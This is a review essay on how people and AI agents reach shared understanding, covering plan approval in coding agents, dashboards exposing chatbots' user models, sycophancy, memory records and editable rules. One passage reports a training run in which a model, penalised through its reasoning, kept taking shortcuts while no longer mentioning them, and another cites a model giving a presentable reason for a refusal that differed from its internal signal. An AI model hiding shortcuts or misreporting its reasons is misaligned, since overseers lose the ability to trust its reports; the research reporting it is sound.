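Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, look at collaboration through two "lenses" and treat going back as an ordinary part of working together. On this view, a user who reopens a plan isn't necessarily undoing progress.

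In the task lens, work is a path across a disc, from the problem at the centre to one of the finished solutions around the edge. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the kind of solution. Suppose the traveller and the agent have nearly settled on a Monday evening flight when they see that a Sunday flight costs much less, even with an extra night in a hotel. On the disc, they move back towards the centre and set out in another direction. A measure of efficiency would count the time spent on the Monday flight as waste, although it led them to the cheaper trip.

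The intent lens shows how the parties choose each move. Each has aims that the other can't see until they express them. When there is more than one way to proceed, the parties weigh the aims they know about, and ignoring an aim amounts to giving it zero weight. If a fixed rule decides whose view counts, the work can go ahead even when the parties don't understand each other, and they may be collaborating in name only. The same is largely true when a user approves every plan without reading it.

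Li and colleagues also argue that full agreement can produce a mediocre result, because nobody explores the alternatives. They recommend keeping some disagreement early on, having agents raise objections at important points, and having interfaces record abandoned routes so that people can reuse them.

The paper is conceptual and presents no user data. It uses a picture to argue that process and outcome are independent, but distance and direction in that picture are independent by definition, so the picture illustrates the claim without supporting it. Cocoa provides some evidence that people work this way. One researcher kept a set of papers the agent had found, then reworked only the next step. Others changed their plans after seeing early results, and some wanted to keep old steps that Cocoa had replaced. Plover keeps replaced steps in a branching record of plan versions.

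### What people hand over with experience

Studies of real use come mainly from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

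Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible. Among the company's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. New users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action instead. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out.

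Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Much of the agreement on method therefore came during the work. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments, and that features such as plan mode may have affected how often it asked.

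A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to Claude or the user. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each user message set off about 10 actions by Claude.

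In a typical session, then, users settle the goal and the general approach and leave most of the details to the agent. This can be enough by Clark and Brennan's standard if the details don't matter to the user. The division is less informative when Claude drafts a plan and the user accepts it, because crediting either side with the decision doesn't show whether the user understood it.

Users who knew more about their task did better. Sessions rated novice reached verified success (with evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those rated novice and 15% of those rated expert still reached verified success. The comparison controlled for the type and value of the work. But a model rated expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the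 other way round, so the rating may partly reflect how the session went. If the pattern is real, a plan should be most useful to people who know enough to find its faults.

### Does approval show understanding or habit?

Accepting a plan doesn't show that the user has read it. In Claude Code, accepting a plan also moves the session from plan mode into the permission mode named in the option the user chooses, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). One option is an automatic mode, in which software helps decide which actions may go ahead. A user may agree with a plan without meaning to give up the chance to check how the agent carries it out.

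Some developers use plans to think a problem through. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers drafted plans with an agent to expose hidden assumptions, and some compared several agents' plans to find gaps. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could edit, the expected behaviour and what it must not touch. A developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) made a point of reviewing the plan after a vague request, before the agent did much work. These accounts show that plans can support real understanding, but not how often they do. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often contained the steps, the files involved and the tests. Tests are particularly useful because the user can later check the result against them.

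Other evidence suggests that habit plays a part. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the assistant had done a task correctly. Three of the twelve users in the Magentic-UI study accepted results they had doubts about. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Venkatesan and colleagues warn that a visible plan may make people too ready to accept progress when the system appears confident.

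Anthropic's usage figures can't settle the question, because they count approvals but don't measure whether the approved work was good. A better test would plant errors in some plans during ordinary use and check whether experienced users caught more of them than new users did. If experienced users approved faulty and sound plans equally often, they would be approving out of habit.

Until someone runs such a test, designers can have the system ask for approval where it matters most. A question such as "Pay €280 with your personal card?" shows the traveller a specific consequence, so her answer is better evidence of agreement than a click at the end of a long plan. Magentic-UI's users wanted this kind of check for payments and emails, but half of them found it unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping basket.

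Looking up unofficial aquarium prices would have passed such a check, since a lookup is easy to undo. An instruction in the plan to use the aquarium's own website might have prevented the problem, but the user would have had to think of it in advance.

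## Can people see and correct what an AI system assumes about them?

A plan can list every step of the Lisbon booking but omit the reason for one of them. If the agent has mistaken the traveller for a business user, the step "compare flexible fares" will look sensible to her, and she can't correct the assumption behind it because the plan doesn't mention it.

An AI system's user model is what the system has inferred or assumed about the person it is working with. Some products store a written profile of each user, but a user model can also exist only in the numbers the system computes while it processes a conversation. User models are often useful, but they can be wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A language model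 may assume the person is French and give the rate for the euro. A Brazilian tourist could spot this mistake from the currency. A wrong assumption about someone's income is harder to spot, because it may only affect which hotels the answer mentions.

### A dashboard for the user model

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, the first full prototype of an interface that shows people a chatbot's user model and lets them change it. TalkTuner ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, so the team could inspect the model's internal state.

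A model like this processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of about 5,000 numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

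Here $h$ stands for the activations, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant. In a simplified model with three activations instead of 5,000, a probe for whether the user is an older adult might have $w = (1, -1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. If $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the total is 3 and the probability is 95%.

To train such probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they already knew. Real data of this kind is scarce, so they used synthetic conversations, as they explain in a later poster, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The probes read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

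Changing the user model uses similar arithmetic. The system adds a vector $v$, which points in the direction of some characteristic, to the activations while the model is writing its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. In the small example, setting $v = w$ and $\alpha = -2$ changes the activations to $(0, 1, 0.5)$. The total falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. The conversation stays the same, but the model continues computing from the changed activations.

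A successful change of this kind is stronger evidence than a successful reading, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The poster therefore separately measures the link from the user's characteristics in the text to the model's activations and the link from the activations to the answer.

The team's test with a trip from Boston to Hawaii illustrates the second link. They asked the chatbot how to get there and changed only its internal setting for socioeconomic status. The answer included a direct flight when the setting was high but not when it was low. A poorer traveller might prefer a cheaper connecting flight, but she would still want to know that the direct one existed.

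TalkTuner adds a dashboard beside the chat window that shows how strongly the model's activations point to each category of user, such as "older adult" or "college education". The dashboard updates as the conversation goes on. The user can also set a category by hand, which steers the model's later answers.

Nineteen people tried the system. After six turns of conversation, its readings were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With so few participants, two or three unusual conversations could produce a gap of that size. If the gap is real, women would have to correct the system more often, and until they did, they would more often get advice meant for someone else. A participant who saw a wrong reading also couldn't tell whether the model had assumed the wrong thing or the probe had misread the model.

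Participants found biases by switching settings and comparing the answers. One lowered the setting for socioeconomic status and saw a ten-day trip to the Maldives shrink to eight days. An eight-day itinerary looks normal on its own, so the bias is visible only when someone compares the two. Participants liked being able to see the readings and felt more in control, but some were uneasy to learn that the chatbot had a representation of them at all.

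Their unease may depend on the kind of inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models can infer personal details, and that this can be useful, but not when people find it intrusive. Experiments on personalised chatbots don't always cover inference. *Tailored to you* (2026) gave models facts about each participant and told them not to speculate further. It calls the effect of a model's own inferences an important gap.

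In the Maldives and Hawaii cases, a user with little money may also find that the dashboard describes her accurately but object to how this affects the flights she is offered. She could set her status to "high" to get the direct flight, but that would probably change the hotels and restaurants too. An interface for correcting assumptions therefore needs to let users stop the system from using an accurate assumption, as well as correct a wrong one.

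### What the model assumes and what is true

A display of the user model should show the assumptions the AI system is acting on, even when they are false. If a chatbot treats a woman as a man, the display should show "man". A probe trained on people's real characteristics learns to predict those characteristics instead.

Choi and her co-authors at the research lab Transluce built their method around this distinction. They start with the "revealed belief", the assumption that shows in a model's answers. They find it by adding a follow-up question whose answer depends on the characteristic. For example, "Where can I renew my driver's license?" doesn't mention nationality, but a reply that names an office in Tokyo reveals an assumption about it. They generate several replies, have another model judge what each one assumes, and average the judgements.

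They then trained a decoder to predict these revealed beliefs from activations. The decoder, a copy of the model under study, receives the activations and a question in ordinary English, such as what nationality the model assumes the user has, and writes an answer. It is more flexible than a probe, which can read only the property it was trained on. The training data covered 74 characteristics, such as how often the user exercises. The researchers held back six others, including gender and age group, to test whether the decoder could read characteristics it wasn't trained on. They ran the whole procedure on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

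For the smaller model, the researchers tested gender on real conversations from the PRISM collection, whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder named the person's actual gender 61% of the time, against 56% when the researchers asked the model directly, and neither figure is far above chance. But the decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on the participants' real gender. When the model is wrong about the user, a display built on the decoder would thus often show the same error, which is what the user needs to know.

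Asking worked much worse with the larger model. The decoder identified gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for a multiple-choice one. Choi and colleagues suspect that asking may become less reliable as models improve. But the difference may be specific to gender, because gender is sensitive and developers train models to be careful about guessing it. The decoder's 47% was no better than a coin toss between male and female, though it had more than two options.

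The measure of revealed beliefs also has weaknesses. When the researchers asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. For gender in the smaller model, they found two questions without such a strong slant, and they kept only the conversations where both gave the same result. They found no questions that worked for the larger model or for other characteristics, so the comparison with revealed beliefs on real conversations covers only gender in the smaller model.

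Transluce also tested whether changing the decoder's reading changes the model's behaviour. The researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a new answer, for example "Lebanon" instead of "Switzerland". When the decoder read every layer of the model, the model's answers gradually shifted too. When it read only a single middle layer, its reading changed but the model's behaviour hardly did, although the two designs were about equally good at reading. A user of a dashboard with controls could therefore correct her country and see the display update, but still get answers based on the old one.

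### A signal that may not be an identity

Transluce's data often contained direct statements about the user, but the hints in ordinary conversation are subtler. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studies models that change their recommendations because of small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games.

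The researchers wrote matched sets of conversations. Conversations in a set had the same topics and number of turns and differed only in whether the user's messages contained cues associated with a particular race, gender or age group. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers then measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions, and how many of the films matched a list of stereotypes. They used 50 pairs for each of nine groups and tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

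The recommendations shifted significantly for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommended films in all five models, while cues associated with white users changed them in none, perhaps because the neutral recommendations already resembled what the models would suggest to white users.

To find a matching signal inside the model, the researchers subtracted the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the version with cues:

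$$\Delta A = A(\text{cued conversation}) - A(\text{neutral conversation})$$

They measured this difference at the layers that pass the cue's effect on to the output. A larger difference went with a larger change in the recommended films, with a correlation of 0.87 in the strongest case. The correlation was weak or absent for several other groups, mostly those whose recommendations had barely changed.

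They then removed the signal. If $\hat v$ is the direction associated with a cue, the model continues with

$$h' = (I - \alpha\, \hat v \hat v^{\top})\,h$$

where $I$ leaves the activations as they are and the second term takes away the part that lies along $\hat v$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 deletes that part exactly, and higher values push past zero. In the model Qwen3-8B, a strength of 5 reduced the shift in recommendations up to nine times as much as a written instruction to ignore demographics. In Mistral-7B, the written instruction sometimes moved the films further towards the cue. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.8 points.

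This result matters to the traveller because most chatbots let her correct them only by typing. She can write "ignore my income", but that instruction may not cancel the effect of the earlier text. Switching off a direction in the model's activations is more forceful but imprecise. The researchers tried to remove one characteristic without changing another in 18 settings. Stereotyped film recommendations fell significantly in seven, and the other characteristic stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. In one Qwen3-8B test, removing race also removed age, which could be a loss for a child who would benefit from recommendations suited to children.

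Yan and her co-authors don't claim that the model infers who the user is. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa and then gets films about Black families may be getting more of the subject they brought up, or the model may have assumed their race. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its cues fit both. Labelling the signal "race: Black" on a dashboard would therefore claim more than the evidence supports. A safer label would be "Recommendations influenced by your mention of Kwanzaa", which would let the user judge whether the influence was welcome.

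### Assumptions about what the user wants

A user model can also include assumptions about what a person wants from a conversation. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied whether such assumptions cause sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users or reassure them when an honest answer would be less pleasant.

The researchers prompted models for the three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. One test question came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and its writer had ignored reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a 50% chance that the user was frustrated by excessive restrictions, 30% that they wanted to be told they were justified, and 20% that they resented social rules in general. Across the collections of personal questions, "seeking validation"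 was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions.

The researchers also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as how much the person wanted emotional support or information. They trained linear probes to predict these scores from activations, then added or subtracted the probes' directions while the models wrote their answers. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted support or validation made the answers more reassuring. Weakening it made them less reassuring, with little loss of quality on an automatic measure. Steering directly against sycophancy reduced it by a similar amount but cut the quality score by more than half in the worst case. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the answers vaguer. Steering did little for factual questions, probably because changing a model's assumptions about the user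 can't give it facts it lacks.

Some of these probes were trained to predict one model's descriptions from another model's activations. For instance, Llama's activations could predict the scores that Gemini gave to the same message. This shows that Llama represents features of the message that Gemini's scores also reflect, but it is weaker evidence that Llama itself had made the assumption. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some other factor in the model might cause the changes.

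The paper also tests whether the assumption fits people who talk to AI systems. One group of participants imagined asking an AI system questions and chose the kind of support they would expect. Another group judged what kind of support the writer of a question wanted from other people. For questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% of the choices in the human setting were for encouragement or comfort, against 58% in the AI setting. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The paper concludes that models copy the norms of conversation between people and don't account for users wanting more objective answers from AI than from people.

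However, the two groups answered slightly different questions, and what people expect from an AI system may differ from what they want. Even in the AI setting, more than half of the choices were for encouragement or comfort, so a model that assumed this would be right more often than not on these messages. Always assuming this, or always assuming the opposite, would fail many people. An explicit interface would work well here, such as a line above the answer that reads "Assuming you want reassurance" with a button for a blunter reply. Cheng and colleagues propose a dashboard of this kind but have not yet shown the assumptions to users.

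In their tests, however, having a model state its assumptions first could make its answer more sycophantic. A designer could collect the assumptions in a separate conversation to keep them from affecting the answer, but then there would be no guarantee that the displayed assumptions are the ones behind the answer.

### Watching a chatbot change over a conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, is the only large controlled experiment on showing activations to users. Its interface shows traits of the chatbot itself, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, not what the chatbot assumes about the user. The experiment still tests whether ordinary people can use readings from inside a model while they chat.

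The researchers found a direction for each trait by having the model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same questions with opposite instructions, for example to be sycophantic or to be honest. They subtracted the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other. During a chat, the interface measures how far the current activations $a$ extend along the trait's direction $v$:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

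It shows the scores for all six traits in a circular chart. A panel below plots the history of one trait turn by turn, and the interface marks the message that caused the largest change.

The study had 246 participants, who each chatted for ten minutes in two sessions. No one had a display in the first session. In the second, some still had none, some had a chart that the system drew once from the chatbot's initial instructions, and the rest had the version that updated. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after chatting, and the researchers compared the ratings with the scores from the activations.

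In the first session, people's ratings were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and talking to the chatbot made the ratings less accurate. In the second, participants with either chart gave ratings closer to the activation scores than those without one, by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants with the updating chart did better than those with the fixed one by a similar margin on the main measure, the average over the conversation, but not significantly better on two secondary measures. Participants without a chart ended the study more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although they hadn't become any better at predicting it.

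These gains have a limit because the researchers scored participants against the same activation readings the display showed them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge a whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy the final chart. But someone who remembered roughly where the chart's readings stayed would do well without learning anything about the chatbot's replies.

For example, one participant asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator, found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and gave empathy the highest possible rating. The activation score for empathy was negative on every turn, so the study counts the rating as a serious error. But the paper itself says the replies read as supportive. Either the participant missed something that the activations revealed, or the score measured something other than what people mean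 by empathy. The researchers had checked the scores against instructions that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the match was very good, but it may not hold in an ordinary chat about audiobooks.

The subject of a conversation may also affect the readings. The empathy reading for another participant's chatbot went from slightly empathetic to clearly unempathetic when the conversation turned to personal finance, and the participant agreed that it had become "robotic and uncaring". A third participant discussed national politics and retirement savings and saw a similarly low empathy reading. Perhaps the chatbot was colder on these subjects, or perhaps the score partly reflects the subject being money. Yan and her co-authors had the same difficulty separating race from topic.

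### Asking, reading activations or showing the reasoning

Suppose the traveller's agent has a panel headed "What I'm assuming about you" that shows "business traveller, price not important". The designer could fill the panel by prompting the model to list its assumptions, by reading its activations, or by displaying the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Each source can mislead the traveller about why the agent offered her the expensive fare.

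Asking the model is the easiest method, and it works with any model. It can also turn up assumptions that nobody thought to look for, as the parking question did. But tests by Plunkett and colleagues showed that a model can report what drives its choices only roughly, even after training in accurate reporting. A model may also give a more presentable account than the true one. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that refused a request and gave the user's safety as its reason, while a decoder reading its activations pointed to legal liability. The decoder may have been wrong, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the model's explanation was false, but it does show that a panel could display either reason with the same apparent certainty.

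A panel filled in by asking the model might also show too little. The larger Llama model did very badly when Transluce asked it about gender, and income is a similarly delicate subject. If a model has learned not to state guesses about whether someone is rich, the panel may stay blank while the fares still reflect a guess.

Activations are harder for a model to disguise, since it computes its answer from them. But people have to label what a probe measures, and a probe labeled "wealth" will return a number even when the activations reflect only the word "conference". The information may also be present without affecting the answer. To check, a designer has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as the TalkTuner team did with flights to Hawaii. Probes also cover only a fixed list of attributes, so TalkTuner's four could not have revealed that a chatbot assumed someone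 was seeking validation. Transluce's decoder accepts any question, but someone still has to think of it.

Written reasoning has an advantage over the other two because the model produces it before the answer and uses it as input. A sentence such as "she's travelling for work, so flexibility matters more than price" can directly affect which fares come first, and the traveller can understand it without training. But the model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer, and training can change how much it writes.

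*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have greatly overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

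The shortcuts weren't about users, but training could hide a model's assumptions about users in the same way. A company that shows reasoning to its customers will get complaints about sentences such as "this person probably can't afford the direct flight". If it trains the model to stop writing them, the sentences will disappear from the panel, but the model may still leave the direct flight off its list. The uneasiness that some TalkTuner users felt suggests that companies would face this pressure.

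People aren't very good at checking reasoning either. Karny and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers trusted a model's reasoning mainly when they agreed with its conclusion, however good or bad the reasoning was. A traveller who likes the fare may not check the assumption behind it.

Wherever the panel's entries come from, the traveller can test one as TalkTuner's participants did, by changing it, asking again and comparing the two lists of fares. The system must keep everything else the same between the two runs, because language models often vary their answers by chance. As with an editable frame, the traveller can't use this test to find an assumption that the panel leaves out.

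Comparing the model's activations with its written reasoning could catch some of those omissions. If the activations pointed strongly to a wealthy user but the reasoning never mentioned money, the system could add a line to the panel or ask her about her budget. None of these studies tried this with users. It would also require access to the activations. The MIT team needed that access too, so it had to use an open model that it could run itself. For a closed commercial model, only the developer could build such a panel, and outsiders could not independently check its readings.

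## Can a lasting record of preferences and rules keep the two in agreement?

Correcting an assumption on a panel settles it for one conversation. In the next one, the agent may go back to guessing unless the correction was saved. A lasting record solves that problem, but it can become outdated as people's circumstances change.

Suppose that after the Lisbon trip the traveller's agent keeps the rule "Always book direct flights". Later her employer cuts the travel budget, and she tells the agent, "From now on, book the cheapest fare." For her next conference, in Athens, a direct flight costs €310 and a flight with one stop costs €190, so the agent can't follow both rules. What it does depends partly on whether the system built the record by observing her or she wrote and edited it herself.

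### A record inferred from the screen

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns about people from screenshots it takes as they type and click. A model turns the screenshots into text, and a language model then updates the system's record of the user in three steps. In the Propose step, it writes statements about the user in plain English, each with an explanation, a confidence from 1 to 10 and a score for how quickly the statement will go out of date. The Retrieve step searches the record for related statements. In the Revise step, the model rewrites the old and new statements together.

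In one example, the record already contains a statement, with a confidence of 6, that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. He then sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system merges this observation with the earlier statement into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10. Contradictory evidence can lower the confidence. A statement whose confidence reaches zero stays in the record, but applications no longer receive it by default. A memory page lets the user edit, delete or add statements.

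The traveller's record might contain "User prefers direct flights". An email about the budget could lead the system to propose "User has to book the cheapest fare". If the Retrieve step finds both statements, the Revise step might produce "User likes direct flights but has to book cheap ones for work", which is about right. But the search starts by matching words, and the two statements share hardly any. If it misses the connection, both stay in the record with high confidence. Either way, the system doesn't ask her, though one participant in the later trial wanted it to ask about statements it was unsure of.

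To test accuracy, 18 people fed their last 200 emails through the system and judged a sample of the statements it wrote. They rated 76% correct, including all those with a confidence of 10. Simpler versions without the Retrieve step, or without both Retrieve and Revise, were about as accurate (73% and 74%). Participants still preferred the full system's statements, choosing them in 62% of their comparisons, compared with 46% and 42% for the simpler versions.

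Shaikh and colleagues measured the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 a system would get by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. In a later trial that used screenshots, participants rated 79% of the statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a system would get by always giving a confidence of 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is less harmful in a booking agent than too much.

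That trial lasted five days and had five participants, all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances. They used Gumbo, an assistant that offered help without being asked. It applied Horvitz's rule for deciding when to interrupt, with a language model estimating the benefits and drawbacks from the record. Gumbo still made so many suggestions that the researchers limited it to one a minute. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two wanted to keep the system. One participant received a moving plan that accounted for a roommate, a budget and a move-in date, none of which they had told the assistant about.

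Some participants were less comfortable reading the record itself. It contained judgements such as "P4 is unhappy with their job", which P4 marked as correct. One person felt validated by a statement about stress, another found such statements judgemental, and a third would have hidden those about ability even if they were true. The researchers consider showing people a softened version. That would be more comfortable to read, but the user could no longer check what the assistant was acting on. An inferred statement the user has never seen isn't common ground either, because only the assistant has it.

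### Memory pages in current assistants

Commercial assistants keep similar records, mostly from conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The newer version of memory keeps a summary that ChatGPT continually updates, and the older one keeps a list of separate items. Users can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it. A "Sources" list under a reply may show which chat, file or memory contributed to it.

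If the traveller types her new rule into the newer version, ChatGPT will probably rewrite the summary. In the older version, "Always book direct flights" may stay on the list until she deletes it. OpenAI doesn't describe any step where ChatGPT points out the contradiction and asks her to choose.

She also can't be sure she has seen everything, because the summary may leave out details and the list of sources may not show every factor behind a reply. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, she has to delete the memory, the chat where she first shared it, and any copies in files or connected apps. If she deletes the rule about direct flights but keeps the Lisbon chat, the preference could reappear from there.

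Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves memories as separate topics during a chat, so a changed deadline carries over to the next conversation. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* adds that each project has its own memory. The traveller could therefore keep "cheapest fare" in a project for work trips without affecting her holidays. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that since August 2026 users have been able to see what Claude remembers "topic by topic" and edit or delete any of it.

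Companies offer these controls voluntarily and could remove them. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators consider requiring them. Feng, Kim and colleagues reviewed 22 agent systems and picked out six interface features that the law could demand, including memory that users can inspect and edit. They argue that memory may contain wrong inferences, or private details that the user wouldn't want the agent to use and that an attacker could extract. An agent also has an advantage over a user who can't see what it knows about her. As a precedent, laws in the US, UK, EU and Canada require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails, which also forces companies to build whatever makes the button work.

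The paper recommends regulating first where developers have the least reason to act. This weakens the case for starting with memory, because many developers already offer editable memory, which users like. Feng and colleagues reply that without regulation, developers might drop a feature for convenience, under market pressure or after an experiment on their users. They also want to stop companies from burying the controls in a settings menu.

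Deciding what counts as compliance would be harder. ChatGPT's summary is editable but incomplete, so it might satisfy a law that required only "editable memory." The paper proposes that evaluators check whether a feature behaves as expected. For memory, they could delete an item and test whether later answers still reflect it. This test wouldn't cover assumptions that exist only in a model's activations, which users can see only through displays like TalkTuner's.

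### Do stated preferences last?

A record is worth keeping only if it stays accurate for a while. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who had written a few sentences in November 2023 about how they wanted AI systems to behave. In September 2025, the researchers showed 530 of them their own statements. Although daily use of language models in this group had risen from 5% to 32%, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences.

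Yet 46.8% edited the statement when they had the chance. Only 8% didn't agree with their old statement, so at least 39% of participants agreed with it and still changed it. The edits averaged 121 characters, about the length of a sentence. People may be inclined to agree with something they know they wrote, and only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part again. The result suggests that broad wishes about an assistant's behaviour can last for two years with small revisions. A specific rule such as "Always book direct flights" is less likely to last because it depends on who pays and how much.

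A record of someone's preferences doesn't guarantee better answers. Kirk and colleagues put information about each person into the instructions of a Llama model, either their demographic details alone or a profile that also summarised their statements and past choices. Participants then compared its first reply with those of three other models, without knowing which was which. They preferred this model in 17.7% of trials and the same kind of model without the information in 22.0%. Much of the difference arose because the personalised replies were shorter. A model trained on each person's past ratings won 31.8% of trials, but one trained on everyone's ratings together won 28.5%, so tailoring the model to the individual added little.

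Newer models don't clearly do better. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 had written to their past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair used the person's memories and the other didn't. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of cases and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest a tie. When the researchers told the models to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose questions where memories changed the answer substantially, so the results give little evidence about questions where memory would make almost no difference.

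Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and made the same choice 68% of the time. People's choices between particular answers therefore seem less steady than their general statements, although the two studies measured consistency differently. A system that infers a lasting preference from one choice could easily record a preference the person doesn't hold.

Participants in *PRISM-X* also found personalisation more acceptable when it used what people deliberately say or rate (an average of 74 on a scale of 0 to 100) than when it inferred preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53). However, inferring preferences requires no effort from people.

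### Rules that the user and the AI both edit

A written rule such as "Always book direct flights" has an effect only if the model follows it. In *Editable XAI* (explainable AI), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by making the rules and the model equivalent. Their tool, CoExplain, displays a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that leads to a prediction. When a user edits the tree, CoExplain converts it into a neural network that makes the same predictions. If $p$ and $q$ are the results of two tests (1 for yes, 0 for no), the network computes "both are yes" as $\max(0, p+q-1)$. CoExplain can then train the network on data and convert it back into a tree, so the user and the AI take turns editing.

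Training aims to reduce a total of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ measures errors on the data. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}$ grows as the new tree's predictions move away from those of the user's tree, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$ grows with the number of edits between the trees. Users set the weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with two sliders to control how far the AI may depart from their own version. They can also restrict the AI to adjusting the numbers in the tests, such as an age limit, and lock any number they want to keep.

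The researchers tested this with 43 people on three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. To create a disagreement, they trained the AI on one set of cases and gave participants a guideline based on a different set. The guideline stood in for the participants' own knowledge. One group could only read the AI's rules, another edited them by hand, and a third edited them with the AI's help.

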